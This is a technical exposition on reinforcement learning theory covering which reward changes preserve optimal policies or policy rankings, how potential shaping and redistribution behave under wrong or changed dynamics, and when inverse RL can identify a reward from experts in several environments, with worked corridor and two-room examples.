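The inequalities from 2000 allow ties, so a reward of zero satisfies them for any policy. They therefore don't guarantee that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies. The condition with Ψ excludes such ties by requiring every non-optimal action to be strictly worse.

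This may be stricter than a designer needs. If two actions are optimal in some state under R, a new reward may favour one of them without misleading the agent. Equality only needs to hold for at least one originally optimal action in each state, and for no action that was suboptimal under R. Every policy optimal for the new reward is then optimal for R, though some policies optimal for R may not be optimal for the new reward.

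If the agent's starting state is also known, the designer can change rewards in states that an optimal agent does not visit, as long as the changes don't make those states worth visiting. In the corridor with a prize of 100, a bicycle that starts at C rides right and never visits B. Suppose the designer sets the reward for moving left from B at 19. Moving left is now the best action at B, and riding back and forth between B and A is worth about 95.3 from there. Turning left from C is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 95.3, or about 84.7, which is less than the 89 for riding right, so the bicycle still rides right. If the reward is 20, turning left from C is worth about 89.5, and the bicycle turns left.

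### Preserving the ranking of all policies

The reward of 0 for right and −1 for left keeps the same best policy in the corridor but changes how the other policies rank. For example, a bicycle that starts at A could follow either of two bad policies. The first turns left at A and right elsewhere, so the bicycle stays at A forever. The second turns left only at D, so the bicycle reaches D and then rides back and forth between C and D. Under the original reward, both policies receive −1 per move forever and have a return of −10. Under the simple reward, the first still has a return of −10, but the second has a return of about −3.8 because it turns right for the first three moves and then turns left only every second move.

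Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if they differ by some combination of positive scaling, potential shaping and successor redistribution. They assume that the agent can reach every state from its possible starting states. The full ranking matters if a learning algorithm does not find the best policy and the designer has to choose between imperfect ones.

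This class is much narrower. Keeping the whole ranking requires multiplying all the penalties by the same factor, while keeping only the optimal policies lets each positive penalty change independently, as long as it stays positive. In the corridor, the original penalties for turning left are about 8.0 at A, 16.9 at B, 18.8 at C and 20.9 at D. The simple reward replaces all four with 1, which no single factor can do, so it keeps the optimal policies but not the whole ranking.

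The proof by Skalse and Abate uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return is the sum of each count multiplied by the expected reward for that state and action, so it is linear in the counts. Two rewards that rank policies the same way therefore have returns that differ only by a positive scaling factor and a constant. The remaining step is to find the reward changes that shift every policy's return by the same constant, which only requires counting dimensions.

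### Counting the free numbers

With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 state-action pairs. A reward function has 10 entries for each pair, one per next state, so it has 400 entries in total. Redistribution keeps each pair's expected reward fixed, which leaves nine degrees of freedom per pair, or 40 × 9 = 360 in total.

The remaining 40 numbers are the expected rewards. Skalse and Abate show that the visit counts of all policies fill a region with 10 × (4 − 1) = 30 dimensions. The changes of expected reward that give every policy the same extra return therefore have 40 − 30 = 10 dimensions. Potentials account for all 10, one for each state, because different potentials always give different expected rewards when γ is below 1. Every such change therefore comes from a potential. The scale factor adds one more dimension, unless all policies are equally good.

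| What has to stay the same | Harmless changes | Dimensions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies, by one rule for all rewards and all dynamics | scaling, potential shaping | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| Q-values in this environment | redistribution | 360 |
| Ranking of all policies in this environment | scaling, potential shaping, redistribution | 1 + 10 + 360 = 371 |
| A unique optimal policy in this environment | any change that satisfies the Bellman inequalities | 400 |

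How useful the 360 dimensions are depends on the environment. If every action has only one possible outcome, all 360 belong to impossible transitions. If every action has two possible outcomes, 320 do, and the other 40 are trade-offs between two possible outcomes, like the one between x and y.

The last row has no missing dimensions because a unique optimal policy imposes no equations on the reward. The recipe contains 10 values of Ψ, 30 penalties and 360 numbers for redistribution, and the penalties only have to be positive. Any sufficiently small change of reward keeps them positive and so preserves the optimal policy. The discount factor gives a rough bound on the size of that change. If no reward changes by more than ε, no optimal Q-value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), so the best actions stay best if the smallest penalty is above 2ε/(1 − γ). In the corridor the smallest penalty is about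 8.0, so each reward can independently rise or fall by up to 0.4.

By contrast, the set in the third row has only 371 dimensions, fewer than the full space. Almost every small change to the reward therefore alters the ranking of some pair of policies, even though the best policy stays the same.

Ties between optimal actions leave less freedom to change the reward, because each additional optimal action in a state turns an inequality into an equation and removes one dimension. If two actions are optimal in one state and the other nine states each have one optimal action, 399 dimensions remain. If every action is optimal in every state, 370 remain, all of which come from potential shaping and redistribution.

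Skalse and Abate also count the classes of rewards that share the same optimal policies. Each state can have any non-empty set of optimal actions, so there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities per state and 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, classes. About a million of these classes have a unique optimal policy, and together they contain almost all rewards. Grouping rewards by how they order all policies instead gives infinitely many classes, so knowing only which policies are optimal leaves most of the ordering undetermined.

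### One changed probability

All this freedom depends on the transition function T. In the earlier example, action a in state s leads to x with probability 0.8 and to y otherwise, for an original reward of 5. Now a second action, b, always leads to y for a reward of 4, and the episode ends in both x and y. Changing the reward for a to 6 when it leads to x and 1 when it leads to y preserves the preference for a, because its expected reward is still 5. If the probability of reaching x changes, the new rewards may no longer preserve that preference.

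| Probability that a leads to x | a, original reward | a, redistributed reward | b, both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |

The redistributed reward makes b the optimal action instead of a when the probability is below 0.6. At 0.5, for example, b is optimal under the redistributed reward, although a is still better by 1 under the original reward.

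The larger the redistribution, the smaller the change in the dynamics needed to alter the agent's choice. Rewards of 35 for x and −115 for y also average 5 when the probability is 0.8. At 0.79 they average 3.5, and the agent again chooses b. Redistributions can be of any size, so even an arbitrarily small difference in the probabilities can change the choice. Rewards for impossible transitions carry the same risk. If the designer sets the reward for landing in z to minus a million, a one in 100,000 chance that a leads to z lowers the expected reward for a by about 10.

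Changing the penalties can also cause the opposite error, in which the best action changes but the new reward still favours the old one. Suppose someone reverses the bicycle's controls at D, so that turning left takes it to the goal and turning right takes it back to C. Under the original reward, the best action at D is now to turn left and collect the prize of 100. The new reward gives 0 for right and −1 for left, so the bicycle keeps turning right and rides back and forth between C and D without ever reaching the goal. If the designer had only scaled the original reward and added potential shaping, the bicycle would have turned left at D.

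## Error calculations: new dynamics and misestimated dynamics

Potential shaping can stop being harmless under new dynamics if a program stores rewards as a function of the state and action alone. As in the earlier combination of shaping and redistribution, the designer then has to replace Φ(s') with its expected value under some transition function T:

R(s,a) + γE_T[Φ(s')] − Φ(s).

Here E_T[Φ(s')] is the average potential of the next state, weighted by the probabilities in T. A neural network that learns to predict shaped rewards from s and a alone does the same averaging, because the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average shaped reward over the next states in its training data.

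Under T, the averaged reward ranks all policies as R does. Under other dynamics T', potential shaping would have contributed γE_T'[Φ(s')] on average, so an error remains:

e(s,a) = γ(E_T[Φ(s')] − E_T'[Φ(s')]).

An agent that maximises the averaged reward under T' therefore behaves as if its reward were R + e.

### Swapping two destinations

Let γ = 0.9. From state s₀ the agent can go left to x or right to y, and it then stays there forever. The original reward is 1 for going left and 0 otherwise. The potential is 10 in y and 0 elsewhere.

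The averaged reward for left is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, and for right it is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Each step spent in y has a reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Staying in y forever is therefore worth −10, or −9 when discounted back to s₀, so going right is worth 9 − 9 = 0. Left is better, 1 to 0, as it is under the original reward.

If the destinations are swapped, so that left leads to y and right leads to x, left is still the better choice because the original reward depends only on the action. But the averaged reward still gives 9 for right, and the penalties at y that cancelled this 9 now follow left instead.

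| Reward | Dynamics | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | either | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged | as designed | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged | swapped | 1 − 9 = −8 | 9 |
| Shaping stored with the next state | swapped | 10 − 9 = 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the program keeps the shaping term as a function of s, a and s'. When left leads to y, the agent receives 1 + 9 = 10 for the move and then −1 per step, for a total of 1. Wherever the agent enters y from, it receives both the bonus for entering and the penalties for staying, so the swap does no harm.

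### A bound on the error

A much smaller change in the dynamics can also matter. The total variation distance between two probability distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, or in other words the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Call it d for the next states of a given state and action. Moving an amount d of probability changes the expected potential by at most d times the difference between the highest and the lowest potential, so

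|e(s,a)| ≤ γ × d × (max Φ − min Φ).

Let ε be the largest error for any state and action. As with any change of reward of this size, no policy's return changes by more than ε/(1 − γ). The policy that is best for the averaged reward may therefore look better than it is by ε/(1 − γ), and the truly best policy may look worse than it is by the same amount. Choosing the one that looks better thus costs at most

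2ε/(1 − γ).

For the swap, d = 1 and the potentials range from 0 to 10, so the first bound gives an error of at most 9. This bound is exact, since the errors are −9 for left and +9 for right. The second bound gives a loss of at most 18/0.1 = 180, although the agent loses only 1.

One reason for this gap is that the agent in s₀ can lose at most 1. The other is that the factor 1/(1 − γ) = 10 allows for an error at every step, while here the dynamics differ only in s₀, which the agent leaves at once. A partial swap isolates this second effect. Suppose each action leads to the other action's destination with probability p. Under the averaged reward, left is then worth 1 − 9p and right is worth 9p, so the agent chooses wrongly when p is above 1/18, or about 5.6%. The bound on the loss is 180p. Since the agent loses either 0 or 1, the bound guarantees the right choice only when p is below 1/180,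 a tenth of the actual threshold.

But no smaller bound holds in general. Suppose the agent can choose left or right again in x and y, with the same destinations as in s₀, and the original reward for left is 17.9 each time. After the swap, the agent behaves as if left gave 17.9 − 9 = 8.9 and right gave 9, so it goes right at every step and loses 17.9 each time, for a total loss of 179.

### Planning with a wrong model

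An agent may also plan with a model T̂ that differs from the true dynamics T. Potential shaping stored as a function of the next state neither helps nor harms such an agent, because the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same optimal policies under T̂. An agent that solves the model exactly therefore makes the same mistakes with either reward.

For example, suppose the original reward is 1 for arriving in x and the agent wrongly believes that left leads there. It goes left and gets nothing. With a potential of 10 in y, it still calculates 1 for left and 9 − 9 = 0 for right, so it goes left again.

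A good potential can't compensate for a bad model, even though it reduces the part of the value that the agent has to predict. The agent's error in valuing an action is the difference between the averages of R(s,a,s') + γV(s') under T̂ and T. Shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and lowers V(s') by Φ(s'), so the expression falls by Φ(s) whatever the next state. Both averages therefore fall by the same amount, and the error doesn't change.

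### Computing the shaping from a wrong model

A designer may instead use the wrong model to calculate the shaping. If the model is used only to choose the potential, the mistake does not change the optimal policy. For example, the distance-based potential in the 1999 grid world assumes that moves succeed with probability 0.8. If the true probability were 0.5, this potential would underestimate the number of steps to the goal, and the agent might learn more slowly.

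If the designer uses the model T̂ to average the potential, the error is the same as if the dynamics had changed from T̂ to T. Suppose the designer of the left-right problem tries each action 20 times, sees no slips and assumes that there are none. If the true slip probability is 6%, the chance of seeing no slips in 40 tries is 0.94⁴⁰, or about 8%. The averaged reward then makes left worth 0.46 and right 0.54, so the agent goes right even though left is optimal.

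This mistake is avoidable because a learning agent observes the state each action leads to. The program can apply Φ to each observed state, and the average of these values then reflects the environment's true transition probabilities.

### Inferring a reward with a wrong model

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs a transition function to interpret behaviour. Suppose an expert goes left to reach x, but in the learner's transition function left leads to y. If the learner assumes that reward depends only on the state, it infers that y is the goal. A robot that plans with this reward and the true dynamics will go right to reach y, the state that the expert avoided.

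A complete swap of dynamics ruins the inference, and the theorems of Skalse and Abate also cover arbitrarily small mistakes. They define a behavioural model as a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The learner assumes one such rule and looks for a reward that would produce the behaviour it has observed. The theorems apply to every rule whose policy is unchanged by successor redistribution under the rule's own dynamics. This includes the rules that produce optimal policies and soft-optimal policies, and the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its optimal Q-value.

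Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that if the assumed transition function differs at all from the one the expert faced, the learner is not guaranteed to infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the agent can reach every state, and that unlimited data lets the learner know the expert's policy exactly. The guarantee would have to hold for every true reward, which may be any function of s, a and s', and for every inferred reward that fits the behaviour.

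This condition is strict because a single change in an optimal policy violates it. Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct transition function to give nearly correct optimal policies, and left the question for later work.

### An arbitrarily small mistake

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the inferred reward's error with a distance called STARC. To calculate the distance between two rewards, they find, for each one, the smallest reward that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution, and scale that reward to length 1. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results. It is 0 if the original rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. The worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, is small if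 and only if the STARC distance is small.

However small the error in the transition function, it is provably impossible to guarantee that the learned reward is within a distance of less than 0.5 of the true reward. A learner that ignored the data and always returned a reward of zero would do as well, because the zero reward is exactly 0.5 from every reward under which some policies are better than others.

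The proof uses redistribution. Suppose the learner believes that action a leads to x with probability 0.8 and to y with probability 0.2, while the true probabilities are 0.79 and 0.21. Let the reward R† give −20 when a leads to x, 80 when it leads to y, and 0 for everything else. Its expected value for taking a is

- 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 80 = 0 in the learner's model;
- 0.79 × (−20) + 0.21 × 80 = 1 in the true environment.

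If some reward fits the expert's behaviour in the learner's model, it still fits after the learner adds or subtracts any multiple of R†. In the true environment, a large enough multiple dominates the original reward, so the best policy takes a as often as possible if the multiple is added and as rarely as possible if it is subtracted. The two resulting rewards rank policies in almost opposite orders, so they cannot both be much closer than 0.5 to the true reward.

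That argument covers a learner that uses the reward under the same dynamics in which the expert acted. A learner may also use the reward under different dynamics. If the expert acted under the 0.8 dynamics and the learner will use the reward under the 0.79 dynamics, the expert behaves identically for R† and −R†, so even a learner with a correct model cannot tell which one is true. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for any behaviour, the rewards that explain it under one transition function include rewards that are as far apart under any other transition function as the STARC distance allows. The paper also extends the result on optimal policies to any behaviour calculated from the optimal Q-values, so a different model of how the expert makes errors would not remove the problem.

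Skalse and Abate give a less artificial example, using a grid whose opposite edges connect. The expert acts on slippery ground, where a move to the right goes right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third, and the other moves slip in the same way. The learner will later use the reward on firm ground, where every move succeeds. One reward might give 1 for each of the three rightward steps, and another might give −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonal ones. Both average 1 for a move to the right on slippery ground. If both also reverse the signs for leftward steps and give 0 for steps straight up or down, the expert behaves identically under both. On firm ground, however, a move to the right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

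A wrong discount factor causes a similar problem. If the designer shapes with γ₁ and the agent discounts with γ₂, the shaping leaves an error of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s'), and scaling up Φ can make this error arbitrarily large. Skalse and Abate prove that no guarantee below 0.5 is possible here either, unless the agent's actions do not affect the next state.

Other mistakes about the expert do less damage. If the learner assumes the wrong weight for the entropy bonus of a soft-optimal expert, the inferred reward is too large or too small by a constant factor but still ranks policies correctly. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such an expert as one with a rescaled reward. More generally, it finds that when an expert is soft-optimal for a reward near the true one, the learned reward transfers about as well as the expert's own reward. This result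 concerns mistakes about the expert, so it doesn't weaken the theorems on wrong transition functions.

### How much depends on large rewards

Skalse and Abate's theorems concern the worst case, and they are severe partly because the distance they use, STARC, ignores the size of a reward. If a reward is divided by a million, the scaled reward and its negative both produce almost random soft-optimal behaviour, yet the distance between them is 1. For this reason Skalse and Abate also find that no behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward is robust to even tiny errors in the observed policy. The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues would be stricter still, because redistribution alone can produce two rewards with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. Under EPIC, a learner therefore has no useful guarantee even with the correct dynamics.

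In both papers, Skalse and Abate note that their negative results might not hold if the learner knows more about the true reward. Suppose it knows that the episode ends in x or y, that arriving in y gives 0, and that only the reward for x is unknown. Left leads to x with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, but the learner believes that left always leads to x and right always leads to y. If the true reward for x is 1, left is better by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The learner infers this difference from a soft-optimal expert's choices and concludes that x is worth 0.8. This estimate is somewhat low, but it correctly ranks x above y, and a smaller mistake about the dynamics would give a smaller error.

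Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out R† but still allows averaged potentials. In the left-right problem, let y have a potential of K instead of 10. A learner that believes there are no slips cannot tell the averaged reward from the original, whatever K is. If the true slip probability is p, the averaged reward favours the wrong action when 1.8Kp > 1. With p = 0.001, K = 556 is large enough for this to happen.

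Limiting the size of the rewards does help. Suppose the expert is soft-optimal with an entropy bonus of weight 1, and that the true reward and every reward the learner considers lie between 0 and 1. Let R̂ be a reward that explains the expert's policy π under the learner's model T̂, and let v(s) be its optimal value there, including the entropy bonus. For a soft-optimal policy,

log π(a|s) = E_T̂[R̂(s,a,s') + γv(s')] − v(s).

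Replacing T̂ with the true T changes the right side by at most d times the range of R̂ + γv, where d is now the largest total variation distance between T̂ and T for any state and action. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values v differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the range of R̂ + γv is at most 1 + γ/(1 − γ) = 1/(1 − γ). Correcting R̂ by at most d/(1 − γ) for each state and action therefore gives a reward that explains the expert under the true dynamics. By the earlier result on soft-optimal policies, this corrected reward differs from the true one only by potential shaping and redistribution. The bound on the policy loss now applies with ε = d/(1 − γ), so an agent that uses R̂ in the true environment loses at most

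2d/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, this bound is 200d. If the model's probabilities are off by d = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2, while the values of the best and worst policies can differ by up to 10. With d = 0.05, the bound is 10, which even the worst policy satisfies. This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which allows rewards of any size and measures the error relative to the difference in value between the best and worst policies. If that difference is only 0.2, a policy that loses 0.2 is as bad as the worst one.

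There does not seem to be a published reply that disputes the theorems. Skalse and Abate call for algorithms that tolerate such mistakes, and cite one that Viano and colleagues proposed in 2021 for wrong dynamics. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) addresses the related problem of learning a reward from stated preferences with an inexact model of the dynamics.

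*Symmetry-Guided Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends an earlier error bound to several agents whose dynamics the learner estimates from data. For every reward compatible with the experts' behaviour under the true dynamics, there is a reward compatible with the estimates that differs from it, for each state and action, by at most

γ Σ |V(s')(T(s,a,s') − T̂(s,a,s'))|,

plus a term for actions that the estimated policy takes and the real experts never do. This has the same form as the averaged-potential error, with a value function V in the place of Φ. It only guarantees that the learner's set of candidate rewards contains a good one, and the learner may return another. The bound can also be loose, because adding a constant to V increases it without changing the actual error. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the model moves a probability of 0.1 from a state worth 100 to one worth 90.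 The expected discounted value changes by 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, but the sum of absolute values gives 0.9 × (10 + 9) = 17.1.

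## Identification theorems: what behaviour in several environments reveals

Two rewards that explain an agent's behaviour equally well in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. A learner who also sees the agent in the second environment can then rule out at least one of them. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same problem with economists who want to predict how investors would respond to a new tax on trades. Past trades show what investors did without the tax, but predicting their response requires knowing what they want.

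If an agent is soft-optimal and its reward depends only on the state and action, its behaviour in two environments is usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant. This leaves less ambiguity than potential shaping would, even though potential shaping is the only fixed addition to a reward that preserves optimal policies under every transition function.

### One environment leaves a value function open

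Let v(s) again be the optimal value in s, including an entropy bonus of weight 1. Solved for the reward, the previous section's formula for a soft-optimal policy becomes

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s,a,s') v(s').

A learner who watches for long enough knows the policy π and the transition function T, but not the value function v. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that v can be any function of the state, and that each choice of v gives exactly one reward under which π is soft-optimal. With n states, the reward therefore has n free parameters. Adding w to v adds w(s) − γE_T[w(s')] to the reward, which is averaged potential shaping with the potential −w.

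Suppose an agent moves between two rooms by pressing one of two buttons. Button a keeps it in its room and button b takes it to the other room. Let γ = 0.5, and compare two rewards:

| Room and button | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1, a | 1 | 2 |
| Room 1, b | 0 | 2 |
| Room 2, a | 1 | 1 |
| Room 2, b | 0 | −1 |

Under the first reward, both rooms are equally good, so only the immediate reward matters and the agent presses a with probability 0.73, as in the earlier example of a soft-optimal policy. The second reward results from raising v by 2 in room 1. In room 1, both buttons now give a reward of 2, but b leads to the less valuable room, so its discounted future value is 0.5 × 2 = 1 lower than a's. In room 2, a gives 2 more reward than b, but b leads to the more valuable room, so its discounted future value is 1 higher than a's. So a is better by 1 in both rooms,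 and the agent again presses it with probability 0.73.

If someone swaps the effects of the buttons, the two rewards lead to different behaviour. An agent with the first reward still presses a with probability 0.73. Solving the Bellman equation for the second reward gives a probability of about 0.34 in room 1 and 0.94 in room 2.

### A second environment gives a linear system

Suppose the learner sees soft-optimal behaviour π₁ under T₁ and γ₁, and π₂ under T₂ and γ₂, for the same reward. Let v and u be the two value functions. Both formulas must give the same R(s,a), so for every state and action

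v(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s,a,s') v(s') − u(s) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s,a,s') u(s') = log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s).

With k actions, there are nk of these equations, all linear in the 2n unknown values. They can never determine all 2n values, because adding a constant bonus to the reward raises both value functions without changing either policy.

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equations have only constant solutions when their right-hand sides are set to zero. They prove that if some reward fits both policies in such environments, that reward is unique up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping with one potential in the first environment changes the reward in the same way as shaping with another potential in the second.

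Rolland and colleagues turn this into a test that a computer can run. They write the left side as a matrix with 2n columns and prove that the behaviour determines the reward up to a constant if and only if the matrix has rank 2n − 1. The rank is the number of linearly independent columns, so a rank of 2n − 1 leaves one degree of freedom, which is the constant.

For the two rooms with the original and the swapped buttons, the rank has to be 3. Let the true reward be the first one, so that the agent presses a with probability 0.73 everywhere and the right sides are all zero. Subtracting the equation for room 2 from the one for room 1 gives

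- for a: 0.5[v(1) − v(2)] = 1.5[u(1) − u(2)];
- for b: 1.5[v(1) − v(2)] = 0.5[u(1) − u(2)].

Both equations hold only if the two differences are zero, so the rooms have equal value and the reward is log π(a|s) plus a constant. Since log(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1, the reward for action a is about 1 higher than for action b in each room, so the second reward no longer fits.

The discount factor can change instead of the dynamics. Rolland and colleagues prove that behaviour under two discount factors in one environment determines the reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions of the state whose expected next value, from each state, is the same for every action. In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues first fitted a reward to the policy of an agent with γ = 0.95. The fitted reward closely reproduced that policy but was far from the true reward. When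 they added the policy of an agent with γ = 0.25, the fit consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant and a small numerical error.

### Why only a constant remains

The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the state and action. Cao and colleagues note that this assumption loses no generality in a single environment, because the learner can average any reward over next states. With two environments, the assumption does rule out some rewards, because the average depends on the dynamics and so can differ between environments.

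If the reward could depend on the next state, observing behaviour in any number of environments with the same γ would not reveal a potential Φ, because adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward never affects behaviour. A reward that depends only on the state and action can include only the average of this term over next states, which depends on the transition function. In two value-distinguishing environments, this average is the same only if Φ is constant, and a constant Φ adds the same bonus to every transition.

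The theorem's assumption of a shared state-action reward can also cover rewards for arriving in a state. Suppose the agent receives g(s') for arriving in s'. Potential shaping with Φ = −g/γ turns this into a reward of g(s)/γ for acting in s. With γ = 0.5, a reward of 1 for arriving in room 1 becomes a reward of 2 for pressing either button there. The learner recovers the second form, which leads to the same behaviour under all dynamics with this γ. If the two environments have different discount factors, the converted rewards differ and a shared state-action reward may not exist.

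The learner can determine the reward's scale because it is given the weight of the entropy bonus. Without that weight, observing more environments would not determine the scale, since assuming a wrong weight only rescales the inferred reward.

A learner who knows that the reward depends only on the state may need just one environment. The condition for this is the same as for two discount factors in one environment, except that some state reward must also explain the behaviour. For example, no state reward explains an agent that presses a with probability 0.73 in both rooms, because the agent would have to prefer room 1 when in room 1 and room 2 when in room 2.

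### Environments that differ but hide the same rewards

Two environments can look very different and still fail the rank test. Keep γ = 0.5, and change what the buttons do:

- In the first environment, a keeps the agent in its room, and b moves it to the other room with probability ¼.
- In the second, a takes the agent to either room with probability ½, and b always moves it to the other room.

Suppose we now change the reward by +1 for a and +1.5 for b in room 1, and by −1 for a and −1.5 for b in room 2. In the first environment, this raises the value of room 1 relative to room 2 by 4. In room 1, the change adds 0.5 more reward to b than to a, but b is ¼ more likely to lead to room 2, which reduces the discounted future value by 0.5 × 4 × ¼ = 0.5. In the second environment, the relative value rises by 2 and b raises the chance of moving by ½, so the reduction is again 0.5. The effects also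 cancel in room 2, so behaviour in these two environments can't reveal the change, whatever its size. The rank is 2 instead of 3.

This failure occurs only because b happens to move the agent with probability ¼ in the first environment. With any other probability, the rank would be 3. Rolland and colleagues found a rank of 35 = 2 × 18 − 1 in all of their hundred random draws of dynamics with 18 states and 5 actions.

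Real problems can have structure that random dynamics lack, such as an exogenous variable, which the agent cannot influence. Suppose the state includes the weather, and tomorrow's weather depends only on today's. An extra reward for every rainy day then has no effect on behaviour, because the agent cannot change how often it rains. Rolland and colleagues prove that with such a variable, observing more experts can never identify the reward up to a constant, even if the chance of rain differs between environments.

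The hidden bonus for rain is also harmless in a new environment where the agent still can't influence the weather. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular third environment. Every reward that fits the experts in the first two environments yields the right soft-optimal policy in the third if and only if every change of reward hidden in the first two is also hidden in the third. In the rank test, this means that adding the third environment must raise the rank by exactly n.

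One test of this used a gridworld with 100 cells, where wind pushes the agent one extra step in one of four directions. Experts under four different wind distributions did not reveal the full reward, and adding more experts revealed nothing further, but the learned reward gave the right policy under a new wind distribution. A second test used a 400-state model of a firm deciding how much to invest, with productivity as the exogenous variable. Two experts gave a rank of 552, short of the required 799, but the transfer condition still held for a third environment with productivity shocks 15 times as large as in the more volatile of the first two. When the learner also knew that the reward was a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, it could determine the reward exactly, including the constant.

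### Nearly equal environments

Suppose the second environment is the original pair of rooms, except that each button has the other button's effect with probability p. The rank is 3 for every p above 0, so in theory even a tiny p is enough to determine the reward. But an error of e in the combined equation for b shifts the estimated difference between the rooms in the second environment by e/(4p). An error of 0.01 shifts it by 0.0025 when the buttons are swapped (p = 1) and by 0.25 when p = 0.01.

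The learner must also know the dynamics accurately enough. Rolland and colleagues prove that the true matrix has the required rank if the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor, where ε bounds the spectral-norm error in each action's transition matrix. When that singular value is small, some non-constant change of reward is almost undetectable from behaviour. If the learner estimates that the buttons are swapped, the condition allows errors of up to 0.5 in the slip probabilities, but if it estimates p = 0.01, the condition allows errors of only about 0.0045.

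Two environments whose hidden directions are close together are poor for identification but good for transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study how well a reward learned in one environment works in another. According to the summary of their result in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward transfers if the parts of it that matter in the new environment overlap sufficiently with the parts that the first one revealed. Principal angles, which generalise the angle between two lines, measure how far apart the hidden directions of the two environments are. The result requires ergodic dynamics, under which the agent keeps returning to every state.

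In the two-room example, the hidden reward changes form a plane in each environment. Each plane contains the constant bonus, so one of the two principal angles between any two planes is zero. The other is about 53° between the original and the swapped buttons, but only 0.46° between the original buttons and those with p = 0.01. A hidden error of length 1 in the original environment therefore has a visible part of length 0.008 when the buttons slip. The transferred reward works well if hidden errors are small, but an error of length 1000 has a visible part of length 8. The worst-case theorems of Skalse and Abate allow rewards of any size, so they do not contradict the result on approximate transfer.

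### Experts who always choose the best action

An exactly optimal expert reveals much less about the reward than a soft-optimal one. In the two rooms, the optimal expert always presses a, whether a is worth 1 more than b or 100 more. Each choice gives only an inequality, and for state-action rewards, even observing the expert in all possible environments may not identify a single reward. In the earlier example where one action was always far better than the other, two quite different rewards had the same optimal policies under all dynamics.

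Rewards that depend only on the state are easier to identify, because a learner who controls the dynamics can offer the expert gambles between states. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who may choose any environment can recover such a reward on d states to within ε, up to scale and an additive constant. The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε).

A simple scheme shows why so few environments are enough. If γ = 0, the expert cares only about the next state, so each state of an environment can be used for a separate comparison. With 1000 states, a knockout tournament finds the best and the worst state in about ten environments. We can set their rewards to 1 and 0 and compare every other state with gambles between the two, as in the earlier proof for state rewards. Each comparison halves the range of possible rewards for that state, so ten more environments determine all the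 rewards to within 0.001.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a sequence of tasks with the same unknown reward. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, it proves that a learner who chooses the tasks and sees the expert's policy in each can identify the reward. It also bounds the number of mistakes the learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks. The adversary can hide part of the reward forever by never setting a task that depends on it, but the learner then makes no mistakes from not knowing that part. Cao and colleagues point out that these results concern state rewards and do not determine the reward's scale.

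### Choosing which dynamics to watch

The theorems on soft-optimal experts assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. When demonstrations are limited, it matters which environments they come from. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin et al., 2026) lets the learner choose from a finite set of dynamics. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one and sees m trajectories of a soft-optimal expert. The aim is to find a reward whose policy loses little in every environment of the set.

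The method assumes that episodes have a fixed length, that the learner knows the dynamics and the entropy weight, and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features with bounded weights. For each available environment, the learner calculates how much the expert's policy would change if the reward changed in each direction. If the policy would change a lot, a few demonstrations reveal that part of the reward. The policy does not change at all under potential shaping, or when the reward changes only in states that the agent cannot reach.

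The response depends on the unknown reward, so the learner first cycles through all the dynamics until it has a usable estimate. It then picks whichever environment would reveal the most about directions on which it has little data. For example, after watching the original two rooms, it would learn much more from swapped buttons than from buttons that slip 1% of the time.

Villin and colleagues prove that after this warm-up, with high probability, the loss in the worst environment of the set is at most of the order

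d* × d_U/(nm),

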